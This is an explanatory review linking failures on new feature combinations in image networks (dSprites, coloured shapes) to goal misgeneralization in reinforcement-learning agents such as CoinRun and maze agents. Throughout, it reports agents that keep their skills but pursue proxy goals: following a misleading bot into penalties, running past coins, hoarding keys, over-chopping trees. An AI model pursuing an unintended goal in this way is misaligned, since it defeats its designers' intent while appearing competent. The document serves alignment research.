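# From toy failures on new feature combinations to wrong goals in deployed AI systems

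## Factors, combinations and learned goals

Compositional generalization is the ability of a machine-learning system to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who knows hearts and the colour blue will recognise a blue heart the first time they see one. Neural networks, which underlie most current AI, do this less reliably, even when the parts are as simple as a shape and a colour. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) classifies the ability as a strong form of out-of-distribution generalization, meaning good performance on inputs that differ systematically from the training data. It is hard to test because nobody knows beforehand how far a new combination is from the familiar ones.

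Agents, which are programs that choose actions in a game, a simulation or the real world, can fail in another way. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent can keep its skills but use them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The clearest demonstrations of both failures come from small synthetic settings, where the experimenters control everything the system sees.

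### The dSprites images

Much of the evidence on new combinations comes from *dSprites*, a collection of synthetic images that Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released. Each image measures 64 by 64 pixels and shows a single white shape on a black background. The images vary in shape (square, ellipse or heart), scale (six sizes), rotation (40 angles), and horizontal and vertical position (32 steps each). A feature that can vary independently of the others is called a factor, and its possible settings are its values. Every combination of values occurs exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. The dataset's own list includes colour as a sixth factor, but its only value is white.

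Matthey and colleagues meant the images as a unit test for models that search for the underlying factors of their data without labels. The images also suit experiments on new combinations because, unlike with photographs, the experimenter has a complete list of possible inputs and can choose which ones to show the network.

A square in the dataset looks the same after a quarter turn, so identical images can have different rotation labels. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) merged such labels in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) kept only the rotations below 90 degrees, leaving about 184,000 images.

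Researchers test a network by splitting the images into a training set and a test set. In an ordinary random split, the test images closely resemble the training images. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) compares this with three harder splits. The interpolation split leaves some values in the middle of a factor's range out of training, and the extrapolation split leaves out the values above a threshold, so both test the network on values it has never seen. The composition split leaves out one corner of the space of combinations, but every individual value still appears in training in other combinations. In all of these splits, the network trains on about 30% of the images and is tested on the other 70%.

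As an example of the composition split, *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) describes a training set with no hearts rotated by less than 180 degrees. This removes half the rotations of one of the three shapes, or about a sixth of dSprites. The network still sees hearts at the remaining angles, and squares and ellipses at every angle. Removing images also makes hearts rarer, and the network might do badly on them for that reason alone, so the experimenters adjusted the sampling so that each shape appeared equally often.

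### Held-out combinations and confounded factors

A grid with two factors, shape and colour, and three values for each is enough to show the most important difference here. (dSprites does not vary colour, so Scimeca and colleagues coloured the shapes white, red, green and blue, which raised the number of images to 2,949,120.) In the grid below, the network trains on every cell except one.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
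|---|---|---|---|
| **Square** | seen | seen | seen |
| **Ellipse** | seen | seen | seen |
| **Heart** | seen | seen | new |

The blue heart is a held-out combination, a pairing of values that each appear in training but never together. Suppose the task is to name the shape. A rule that used only colour would fail in training, because red squares and red ellipses need different answers. The eight training cells therefore push the network towards using shape, and the blue heart has a clear correct answer. However, a network could memorise the eight cells as separate patterns, do perfectly in training, and have no sensible answer for the ninth.

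In the next grid the network sees only the diagonal.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Square** | seen | new | new |
| **Ellipse** | new | seen | new |
| **Heart** | new | new | seen |

Shape and colour are now confounded factors. They always vary together in training, so a network sorting the images into classes 1, 2 and 3 can reach 100% using either one, for example by putting all squares or all red things in class 1. Scimeca and colleagues built their training sets this way, then tested which rule a network had learned by showing it images from cells off the diagonal. A network that uses shape puts a blue square in class 1, while one that uses colour puts it in class 3. No network can score perfectly on both shape and colour over all nine cells. One that follows colour perfectly agrees with the shape labels only in the three diagonal cells, so it scores one third on shape,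 the same as guessing.

With the diagonal grid, both rules fit the training images, and "sort by shape" is the right rule only because somebody intended it. The literature does not always distinguish the two grids. For example, Schott and colleagues illustrate a composition split with small hearts and large squares in training and small squares and large hearts in the test. These training images form a diagonal of a two-by-two grid, so size and shape are confounded.

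Many cases lie between the two grids, and they differ in coverage, which is the share and arrangement of the possible combinations that the training data contains. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, control the share with two numbers, *n* values per factor and *k* combinations per value, so that training fills *n* × *k* of the *n* × *n* cells. With *n* = 3, *k* = 1 gives the diagonal and *k* = 2 fills six of the nine cells.

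Which combinations are included matters separately from how many. One set of five cells contains squares and ellipses in both red and green, plus the blue heart. Every shape and colour appears, but heart and blue occur only together, so they are confounded. Another set of five contains squares in all three colours and all three shapes in red. It covers the same share of combinations, but no two values occur only with each other. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) calls the second arrangement connected, meaning that no group of values appears only in isolation from the rest.

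### What decides between rules that fit

When several rules fit the training data, a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one over another. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this in terms of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training reaches depends on the inductive bias and on chance, such as the random values the parameters start from.

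Inductive bias has several sources. Schott and colleagues distinguish the format in which a model must represent its input, the network's architecture, and earlier training on other data. The training objective also matters. In *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) call a factor "loud" if changing it alters the image a great deal. In their experiments, models that learned by reconstructing images picked up quiet factors poorly. A preference does not always carry over from one setting to another. The classifiers of Scimeca and colleagues strongly favoured colour, but in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to seek coloured objects and found that they generalised more by shape.

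One kind of internal structure would make held-out combinations easy. A network turns each image into a long list of numbers, a vector, before it answers. Linear factorization means that this vector is close to a sum of one vector per factor value, so that

u(blue, heart) ≈ u(blue) + u(heart).

If that holds throughout the grid, the vector for the missing cell follows from three cells that the network did see:

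u(blue, heart) ≈ u(blue, square) + u(red, heart) − u(red, square).

The contributions of "red" and "square" cancel, leaving blue plus heart. This cancellation is impossible on the diagonal grid, because training supplies only the sums for red square, green ellipse and blue heart, and those sums do not show how much of each vector comes from the colour and how much from the shape. Uselis and colleagues measured how closely real networks approach this additive structure.

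### From rules to goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earned more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that determines the agent's next action from what it observes. An observer can often describe a policy by a goal, such as reaching a certain place. Shah and colleagues use "goal" in this sense, as a description of behaviour, and their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or desire anything.

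One of their examples shows the main distinctions in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert bot walked the correct route beside it, and the agent learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong route. The agent still avoided obstacles as well as before, but it followed the new bot and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one, even though the feedback in training was correct. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is a capability failure, in which a system loses the skill itself and does nothing sensible. An agent that competently pursues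 the wrong goal can do more damage than one that has lost its skills. Here, an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, well above the one that followed the wrong bot.

"Follow the bot" was the agent's proxy goal, an unintended goal that matched the intended one throughout training. The standard example comes from the video game CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level ran to the end and generally ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran that experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the real goal, either because it depends on simpler features or because it gives reward more often along the way.

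The formal definitions of goal misgeneralization differ slightly. Langosco and colleagues compare whether an agent's path through a new environment is better explained by something maximising some reward or by an unoptimised mechanism. They count the case as goal misgeneralization if the reward-maximising explanation fits better and the agent still earns little of the intended reward. Shah and colleagues don't use a reward function, so their definition also covers systems that learned from text or examples. They also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a better prompt or a little extra training would quickly produce the right behaviour. An agent that could not have done the intended task has a capability problem, whatever else it seems to be pursuing.

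Researchers need evidence that a low score comes from a wrong goal rather than a lack of skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports how well agents do on the proxy goal, which is not used in training, in levels where the proxy and intended goals call for different behavior. A low score on the intended goal and a high score on the proxy point to goal misgeneralization. The proxy is sometimes hard to define, so in a game that rewards agents for opening chests with keys, the study counts the keys an agent carries. These levels contain at most three reachable chests, so a fourth key is useless and suggests that the agent values keys too highly.

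Misspecification is a separate fault, in which the training feedback rewards something other than what the designers intended. If the designers of the sphere task had rewarded the agent for staying close to its partner, then following the wrong bot would have been misspecification, because the agent would have been doing what earned reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

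### Deployed systems and their laboratory versions

"Deployed systems" here means released language-model assistants and agents, vision-language models (which relate images to text), and robot policies (which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements). All of them are built on pretrained models, which are first trained on very large, broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. The adaptation can be a long process. Brown and Young list supervised fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and note that developers use some of these stages specifically to shape a system's values.

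There is less evidence about released products than about laboratory versions, which are released models that researchers have altered or stand-ins built to exhibit an effect. The evidence on vision models is close to deployment. Uselis and colleagues trained small classifiers on the features computed by two widely used pretrained families, CLIP and DINO, which they left unchanged. The evidence on robots is further from deployment. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) worked partly in simulation and partly with π0, a pretrained robot policy that they fine-tuned on their own demonstrations. Their fine-tuning data paired one camera viewpoint with one instruction and a second viewpoint with a second instruction, which is again a diagonal.

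Experiments on language models can be even further removed from deployed systems. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) started mainly from a small open-weight model, Gemma 3 1B, and trained two scripted patterns of behaviour into it before studying which one reinforcement learning would bring out. They present the results as existence proofs and do not expect them to look much like failures that arise naturally. Brown and Young's agents are less like deployed systems still, since they navigate mazes of eight by eight cells and have no language. Some evidence does come from models that were not constructed for such experiments. Shah and colleagues include InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model from OpenAI, among their examples of goal misgeneralization.

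### The question and three answers

Do failures on new combinations of simple factors predict how agents and large pretrained models will behave, and in particular which goals they will pursue, when familiar features appear in new combinations?

One view is that failures on new feature combinations and wrong goals in deployed systems have the same cause. In both cases, the training data fits more than one rule, and inductive bias determines which rule the system learns. On this view, which draws on the framework of Shah and colleagues, a grid of coloured shapes is a small, convenient model of how an agent acquires its goals.

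A second answer is that the failures are different problems, based on the distinction Langosco and colleagues draw between losing a capability and using it to pursue the wrong goal. A network that misreads a blue heart lacks a skill, so its errors are little evidence of what a skilled agent will try to achieve.

According to the third, results from small networks on small grids are uninformative about large models because modern training data is so large and broad. Its supporters can cite Redhardt and colleagues, who found that standard networks come to handle held-out combinations as data and model size grow, if training covers the space of combinations well enough.

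## The view that both failures come from ambiguous training data

On this view, a misnamed shape and a wrong goal have the same cause. In both cases, the system learned a rule that fit its training data but differed from the one its designers intended. The designers could not detect this from the training score, because every rule that fits the data gets the same score. The two rules gave different results only when factors that had varied together in training occurred in a new combination.

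### The same diagonal in images and in CoinRun

The simplest case is the diagonal grid, where training contains only red squares, green ellipses and blue hearts. Suppose a network must name the colour and shape in each image but has learned to detect only the colour. It names the shape that went with that colour in training, so it makes no mistakes on the three training combinations. The table shows its answer for every image, with the true colour at the top and the true shape on the left.

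| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Square** | red square | green ellipse | blue heart |
| **Ellipse** | red square | green ellipse | blue heart |
| **Heart** | red square | green ellipse | blue heart |

In the six new cells, the network names all six colours correctly and gets all six shapes wrong. This is worse than blind guessing, which would get about two shapes right. A network that read only the shape would get every shape right and every colour wrong. Anyone who knew which factor a network had learned to read could predict every answer in the table.

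The training levels in CoinRun fill only the diagonal of a two-by-two table, where one factor is the place in the level (the end or elsewhere) and the other is whether the coin is there.

| | Coin | No coin |
|---|---|---|
| **End of the level** | seen | new |
| **Anywhere else** | new | seen |

Going to the coin and going to the end earn the same reward on every training level. Moving the coin produces both new cells, a coin in the middle and an end without a coin. In this test, Langosco and colleagues' agents generally ran to the end. The agents had learned to use position, much as the network in the worked example had learned to use colour. The feedback was correct in both cases, since every shape label in the grid was true and the agents earned reward only for reaching the coin.

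Real networks make the mistakes in the worked example, though less uniformly. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) describes tests of models trained on pictures of coloured solid objects, where each colour went with a particular shape. The models then had to redraw pictures showing combinations of colour and shape they had never seen. They mostly got the colour about right, but the standard models often drew the shape that had gone with that colour in training.

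### Early experiments with missing combinations

Most early experiments removed far fewer combinations than a diagonal does. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) used autoencoders. These networks compress an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and then redraw the image from the code. A code is disentangled if each number tracks a single factor. Many researchers expected disentangled codes to make new combinations easy, since a network could set the numbers for shape and position separately.

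The experimenters divided each of the five dSprites factors into three bands, giving 243 combinations, and removed one of them, small ellipses at certain angles near one corner. All the models could still redraw the missing images. They then removed every square from the right half of the image, about a sixth of the dataset, but kept squares on the left and the other shapes on the right. All the models failed to redraw the missing squares, however disentangled their codes were. Even a drawing network that received the true factor values as input could not produce a square on the right.

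In another task, the model had to change one property of an image to match another image. With the single combination missing, the reconstruction error (a negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) was 37 on the training images and 14 on the missing ones. With a whole range of combinations missing, the errors were 50 and 346. The kinds of mistakes also support the shared-cause view. Models with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled models drew the most similar shape they had seen in that place.

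These results left open whether the models misread the new images or read them correctly and then drew them badly. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) tested this by inspecting the codes. The models again put the missing squares in the right position but drew them as another shape, such as an ellipse. The codes for these squares had shifted towards those of combinations from training, so the models had misread the images before drawing them. The same shift appeared in networks trained only to report the factor values, with no drawing stage.

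The same study also found that models handled new combinations well when certain pairings of floor colour and wall colour were missing from the training pictures of a simple room. Floor and wall occupy different pixels, so a network can learn each colour separately. But shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the network has to learn how they interact. Whether a missing combination causes a failure therefore also depends on how the two factors affect the image.

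Schott and colleagues ran the broadest early test, with 17 learning methods and more than 2,000 trained models. Performance fell on nearly all of their harder splits compared with a random split, and it fell most on photographs of real objects attached to a robot's finger. The drop was small in some cases, such as new combinations in a dataset of generated faces. When only one factor took an unfamiliar value, the models still predicted the other factors almost as well as usual, but for the unfamiliar factor they tended to predict a value closer to the training average than the true value was.

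### More images or more varied images

None of this shows whether the networks needed more images or more varied ones. Uselis and colleagues tested the two separately. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, from random starting parameters to name two factors at once. Each of a factor's *n* values appeared in *k* combinations during training, so *n* = 3 with *k* = 1 is the diagonal grid. Other features, such as position, varied freely and had no labels. The test was generous because the researchers kept the version of each network that did best on the new combinations themselves.

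With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the networks were close to 100% accurate on the pairs they had seen. On new pairs, their accuracy at naming coloured handwritten digits fell by about 78%. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one factor fell much less. For example, it fell by only 3% for orientation in a set of abstract shapes, and by 17% for object colour in the pictures of a room. This resembles the worked example, where accuracy stays high on one factor and falls sharply on the other. The paper summarises the drops in these basic tests as 27 to 95%, a range that leaves out the factors with small drops.

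They then returned to the diagonal, with *n* = 3 and *k* = 1, and added images without adding combinations. The training sets grew from 7,500 to 30,000 images for two of the datasets, and up to 120,000 for two others. After a fourfold increase, accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. The shared-cause view predicts this, because another thousand red squares fit "red" and "square" equally well. The drop is larger than the worked example would suggest. A network that read only colour would score 50% averaged over the two questions, so a drop of more than half means that the networks got both factors wrong on some new combinations.

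More varied training images did help. Accuracy on new pairs rose when the networks saw more values of each factor, and also when they saw more pairings of the same values. In the clearest comparison, which held the number of images at 60,000, ResNet-50 got 66.0% on new pairs when each digit appeared in four of ten colours and 95.1% when each appeared in eight. With photographs of real objects, accuracy also improved with the variety of images and not with their number.

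The researchers also studied how the networks' internal features changed as training included a larger share of the combinations. To see what information the features contained, they trained a simple classifier on them, using a balanced sample of all combinations, including those the network had never seen. They describe three phases, although the paper is inconsistent about where the middle one begins.

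With fewer than about 10% of the combinations, the new classifier could not reliably recover the factors, and the network's own answers on new pairs were no better than chance. Between about 10% and 75%, the new classifier recovered the factors almost perfectly, but the network's own accuracy on new pairs was only 60 to 80%. Above 75%, the features were close to linearly factorized, with a sum of one vector per value explaining more than 80% of the variation, and the network's accuracy on new pairs passed 90% on most of the datasets.

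The middle phase is evidence for the shared-cause view. The network had the information needed for the right answer, but the rule that training had built on it gave wrong answers for new pairs. This is more like an agent that sees the coin and runs past it than one that cannot see it.

### Why one factor dominates

The experiments show that networks fall back on familiar pairings, but not why. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) gives a mathematical explanation for kernel models. In a kernel model, the internal representation of each input stays fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that turn this representation into an answer. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like this. The paper also assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components, such as a shape or a colour, they share.

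They prove that such a model can only add up values. It assigns a value to each component and to each conjunction of components (a particular combination, such as "red and square") that occurred in training. For an input with two components, z₁ and z₂, that appeared together in training, the answer is

f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The last term belongs to the conjunction, and it lets the model memorise any training set. If the two components never appeared together, this term is missing and the answer is

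f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

The model fails because some of the credit that belonged to the components went to the conjunction during training. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, a model adds two numbers between −4 and 4 after training only on pairs that contain a 0. Among the solutions that fit, gradient descent finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads the credit over everything the model represents. How much each part gets depends on its salience, a measure of how strongly the model represents it. If each number has salience 0.4 and the pair has 0.2, two thirds of the credit in 3 + 0 = 3 goes to the number 3 and one third goes to the pair "3 and 0". The number 3 then contributes 2 to a sum, and the number 4 contributes about 2.67. On 3 + 4, which was not in training, the model answers 4.67 instead of 7. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. It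 occurs even though the data fit the right rule and the model has partly learned it.

The same arithmetic explains the worked example. Suppose that colour has salience 0.5, shape has 0.3 and the pair has 0.2, and that the model trains on the diagonal grid. For a red square, the answer "square" scores 1, with 0.5 from red, 0.3 from the shape and 0.2 from the pair. For a red heart, "square" gets 0.5 from red and "heart" gets 0.3 from the shape, so the model answers "square". If the question is about colour, "red" gets 0.5 and "blue" gets 0.3, so the model answers "red". On new combinations, it therefore gets every colour right and every shape wrong. If shape had the higher salience, it would do the opposite. In this model, the inductive bias is how strongly the representation encodes one factor relative to the other.

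Another of their tasks shows how a cue can dominate even when it does not fit all the training data. Each input has a context, A or B, and two features, also called A and B. Each feature has six possible values, three in category 1 and three in category 2. In context A the answer is the category of feature A, and in context B it is the category of feature B. The hardest version removes from training every case with feature A in category 2 and feature B in category 1, which leaves 27 of the 36 feature pairs. Of those 27 pairs, 18 have the answer category 1 in context A, and 18 have the answer category 2 in context B. A model can get two thirds of the training cases right from the context alone and memorise the rest.

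Models that predict the category from context alone get every missing case wrong, because the correct answers there are category 2 in context A and category 1 in context B. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this shortcut bias. In their simulations, each model got either all of the missing cases right or none of them, depending on details such as its depth. When training left out only 4 of the 36 pairs, context alone gave the right answer in 9 out of 16 training cases, and a much wider range of models learned the real rule.

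They also tested these predictions on ordinary deep networks, with images of digits and everyday objects in place of abstract components. On the addition task, the networks' answers for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the theory predicts, and mostly improved with larger training sets. On the context task, the networks scored below chance in the hardest version and above chance in the easier ones. The match is only qualitative. The networks' representations changed during training, which the theory does not allow for, and its exact formula did not hold. In 1,800 disentangled models trained on dSprites, the average behaviour was still close to additive, but the predicted link between salience and error did not appear. The researchers did not test very large models such as language models.

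The training objective can also mix factors together. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models on images in which some factors were correlated. In one dataset, larger objects usually appeared at larger camera angles. The models were autoencoders, most of them designed to encode each factor as a separate number. In one group of 180 models trained on strongly correlated data, even the most disentangled model had two numbers that each tracked a mixture of size and angle.

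This happens because these models assume the numbers in their codes vary independently. If one number held size and another held angle, the model would treat every pairing of the two as common, even those rare in the training data, and so would fit the data worse. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model of this kind that matches the training distribution exactly cannot represent the correlated factors separately. A small number of labels after training was enough to separate them, so the information had survived, as it did in the middle phase of the ResNet experiments.

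### Whether a held-out cell is ambiguous

A critic could accept this explanation for the diagonal grid but deny that it applies to most toy experiments. If only the blue heart is missing from training, "name the shape" is the only simple rule that fits all eight training cells. The training data is then sufficient to learn the rule, so getting the blue heart wrong looks like poor learning rather than a choice between equally good rules.

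One reply is that the eight cells single out the right rule only for a learner that already prefers simple rules. An example with six training cells shows this more clearly. Suppose the training data contains red squares and hearts, green squares and ellipses, and blue ellipses and hearts. A network could learn to tell squares from hearts among red things, squares from ellipses among green things, and ellipses from hearts among blue things. It would fit the training data perfectly but get the shape wrong in all three new cells (red ellipses, green hearts and blue squares), because the correct shape is never one of the two it learned for that color.

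A different learner could succeed with the same six cells. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough for perfect performance on all the others if the network's features have the additive structure of linear factorization and the vectors for the different values are sufficiently independent. The vector for the missing blue square, for example, is

u(blue, ellipse) − u(green, ellipse) + u(green, square).

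All three of these cells are in training. The ResNets trained with *n* = 3 and *k* = 2 had data arranged this way and still failed, so they lacked the structure that would have made the data sufficient. Whether a training set identifies the right rule therefore depends on the learner as well as the data.

Schott and colleagues also reply that removing combinations makes independent factors correlated. In the eight-cell grid, a quarter of the images are blue and a quarter are hearts. If the two factors were independent, one image in sixteen would be a blue heart, but there are none, so blue is weak evidence against a heart. In the context task, where the missing region is large, leaving out a quarter of the feature pairs turned a cue with no predictive value into one that was right two thirds of the time.

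The critic is mostly right when the gap is small. On the eight-cell grid, with saliences of 0.4 for colour, 0.4 for shape and 0.2 for the pair, the kernel model gives "heart" a score of about 0.77 for the missing blue heart and the other two shapes about 0.04 each. Some score leaks to the wrong shapes, but the model still gets the answer right. The autoencoders also coped when one combination out of 243 was missing. Real networks sometimes do worse. On the abstract shapes, ResNet-50 trained on 13 of the 14 possible partners for each value and still got only 80.1% on the missing pairs. That is a real weakness, but it is far from the total failure on shape in the worked example.

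The two failures also need different remedies. A learner with a better inductive bias could get the right answer for a held-out cell from the existing data. When the training data lies only on the diagonal, a better learner helps only if its preference happens to match the designers' intention, because the data contains no information about that intention. Determining which rule they intended requires images from off the diagonal or other information about what they want.

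### The splits that bear on goals

This distinction decides which toy results are relevant to the goals of agents. In the strict cases of goal misgeneralization, the proxy goal matched the intended goal throughout training, as on the diagonal. The relevant image experiments are therefore those that confound two factors completely. They include the tests by Uselis and colleagues with *k* = 1, the coloured shapes of Scimeca and colleagues, and the confounded solid objects in *Right for the Right Latent Factors*. Like a CoinRun level with the coin moved, these experiments test which of two features that always occurred together in training the system learned to use.

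Real training data is seldom perfectly confounded, so splits with strong but incomplete correlations are also relevant. The context task is the best model of this case. A system can learn to rely mainly on a proxy that is usually right and memorise the exceptions. For example, if the coin was at the end of nearly every training level, an agent might learn to run to the end and treat the few other levels as special cases. The theory suggests that this becomes less likely as the exceptions grow more common and more varied.

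Training splits that leave out only a few feature combinations provide little evidence about goals. The training data already penalises any rule that uses the wrong factor alone, so these splits mainly test skill. When a network draws an ellipse where a square should be because it has never seen a square there, it has fallen back on a memorised case, and there may be no single alternative rule that it follows everywhere. Interpolation and extrapolation splits are even less relevant to goals, since they test values the network has never seen rather than conflicts between familiar ones.

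## The view that misreading a combination and pursuing the wrong goal are different failures

A classifier that mistakes the first red square it sees for a heart has lost a skill. A CoinRun agent that runs past a coin still jumps over gaps and avoids monsters, but it ends up in the wrong place. On this view, the first kind of failure is poor evidence about the second.

Langosco and colleagues expect wrong goals only where training was varied enough to produce robust skills, and where some proxy matched the intended goal in training but differs from it later. With too little variety, agents tend to memorise sequences of actions that fail in new levels. Goal misgeneralization therefore requires skills that already generalise, and the networks in many of the image experiments lacked such skills. A larger model or dataset might improve an agent's skills but leave the wrong goal in place, making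 the agent better at pursuing it.

However, Langosco and colleagues see the two failures as related. They note that classifiers relying on unreliable features also generalise competently in the wrong way, and that skill and goal are hard to separate in such systems. Separating them is easier in reinforcement learning, where skill roughly corresponds to knowing how the environment responds to actions, and the goal to knowing which outcomes earn reward.

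### CoinRun with the coin moved

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of video games in which a program generates each level. The agent starts at the left, receives only the pixels on the screen, and has to get past obstacles and enemies. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks with no memory of earlier frames for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

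They then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. Agents trained with different random seeds consistently ran to the end.

The clearest counts come from a replication in *CoinRun* by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023). They trained an agent for as long and on as many levels as in the original experiment, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that cycled through moving right, jumping right and moving down-right collected it in 55.50%. Many coins lie on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can pick them up without aiming for them. The trained agent's small advantage could come from dying less often.

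Two other checks compared the agent with one that ignores the coin. Shah and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agent, which earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would miss it, and their agents missed it less often. The agents may therefore have had a weak tendency to go for the coin, but it had little effect on their behaviour.

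Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. When 2% of the levels had a random coin, the agents missed the moved coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the misses further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, gave an earlier account of this work. A commenter, adamShimi, read the post's plot as showing that the 2% share cut the failures to about a third. adamShimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose, which suggests that the harder goal made the agents somewhat less skilled.

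Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions. An agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

These results give some support to the view that the two failures are different. The ResNets of Uselis and colleagues needed to see about three quarters of all combinations to do well on new ones, whereas a few per cent of unusual levels were enough to redirect the CoinRun agent. The comparison is loose, though. If training used the usual 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels, and their coins lay all over the map. Those levels covered the combinations of coin and position thinly but widely, while the ResNets never saw some combinations at all.

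### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, but the actor does not use them to choose actions during play. Both take their input from a shared network that processes the image.

To find out what the critic's value estimate depended on, Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage.

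They then made the wall at the end permeable. An agent that sought the wall should have stopped there or turned back after passing through it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. The actor had learned "move right", while the critic had learned something closer to "reach the wall".

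Moving right, reaching the wall and reaching the coin were confounded throughout training. The agent's two parts resolved this ambiguity differently, although they shared the same image features and experience. The features an agent extracts from its images therefore do not determine which goal it learns, which supports the view that tests of image recognition are a poor guide to goals. The difference between the two parts also shows that describing the agent as having a single wrong goal is a simplification.

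### Wrong goals without a new pairing

In the first of the two maze tasks, a mouse had to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer marked exactly where the cheese was.

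The keys-and-chests task has no perfect proxy. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

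Keys and chests appeared together in both training and test, and only their proportions changed, so a test of held-out combinations would not have covered this failure. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because keys appeared more often than rewards.

Shah and colleagues add cases in which the situation changes for other reasons:

- In one grid game, an agent collected apples for reward and picked up shields against monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100 steps did not make this mistake.
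- In another, an agent earned reward for chopping trees, which regrow more slowly when few remain. Early in training it chopped badly, so learning to chop faster always paid. Once it was good enough, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned restraint.

The tree game is the hardest case for the shared-cause view to explain, because the agent's own growing skill created the situation in which its goal was wrong. The monster game is closer to the diagonal grid, since "collect shields" and "collect shields while monsters are present" gave nearly the same behaviour in short episodes. The agent received no reward for collecting a shield, which was evidence against the first rule, but that evidence was too weak to matter during training.

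### Agents, devices and ambiguous environments

The formal definition of Langosco and colleagues compares two explanations of a path, τ. Either an agent pursuing some reward R produced it, or a device d did, meaning a fixed rule that does not aim at anything. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand (η):

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

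In goal misgeneralization, the first probability is higher on average, although the policy earns little of the intended reward. The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, with one possible reward for each reachable square. A device chose its next move based on what was directly in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

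| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after the start has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

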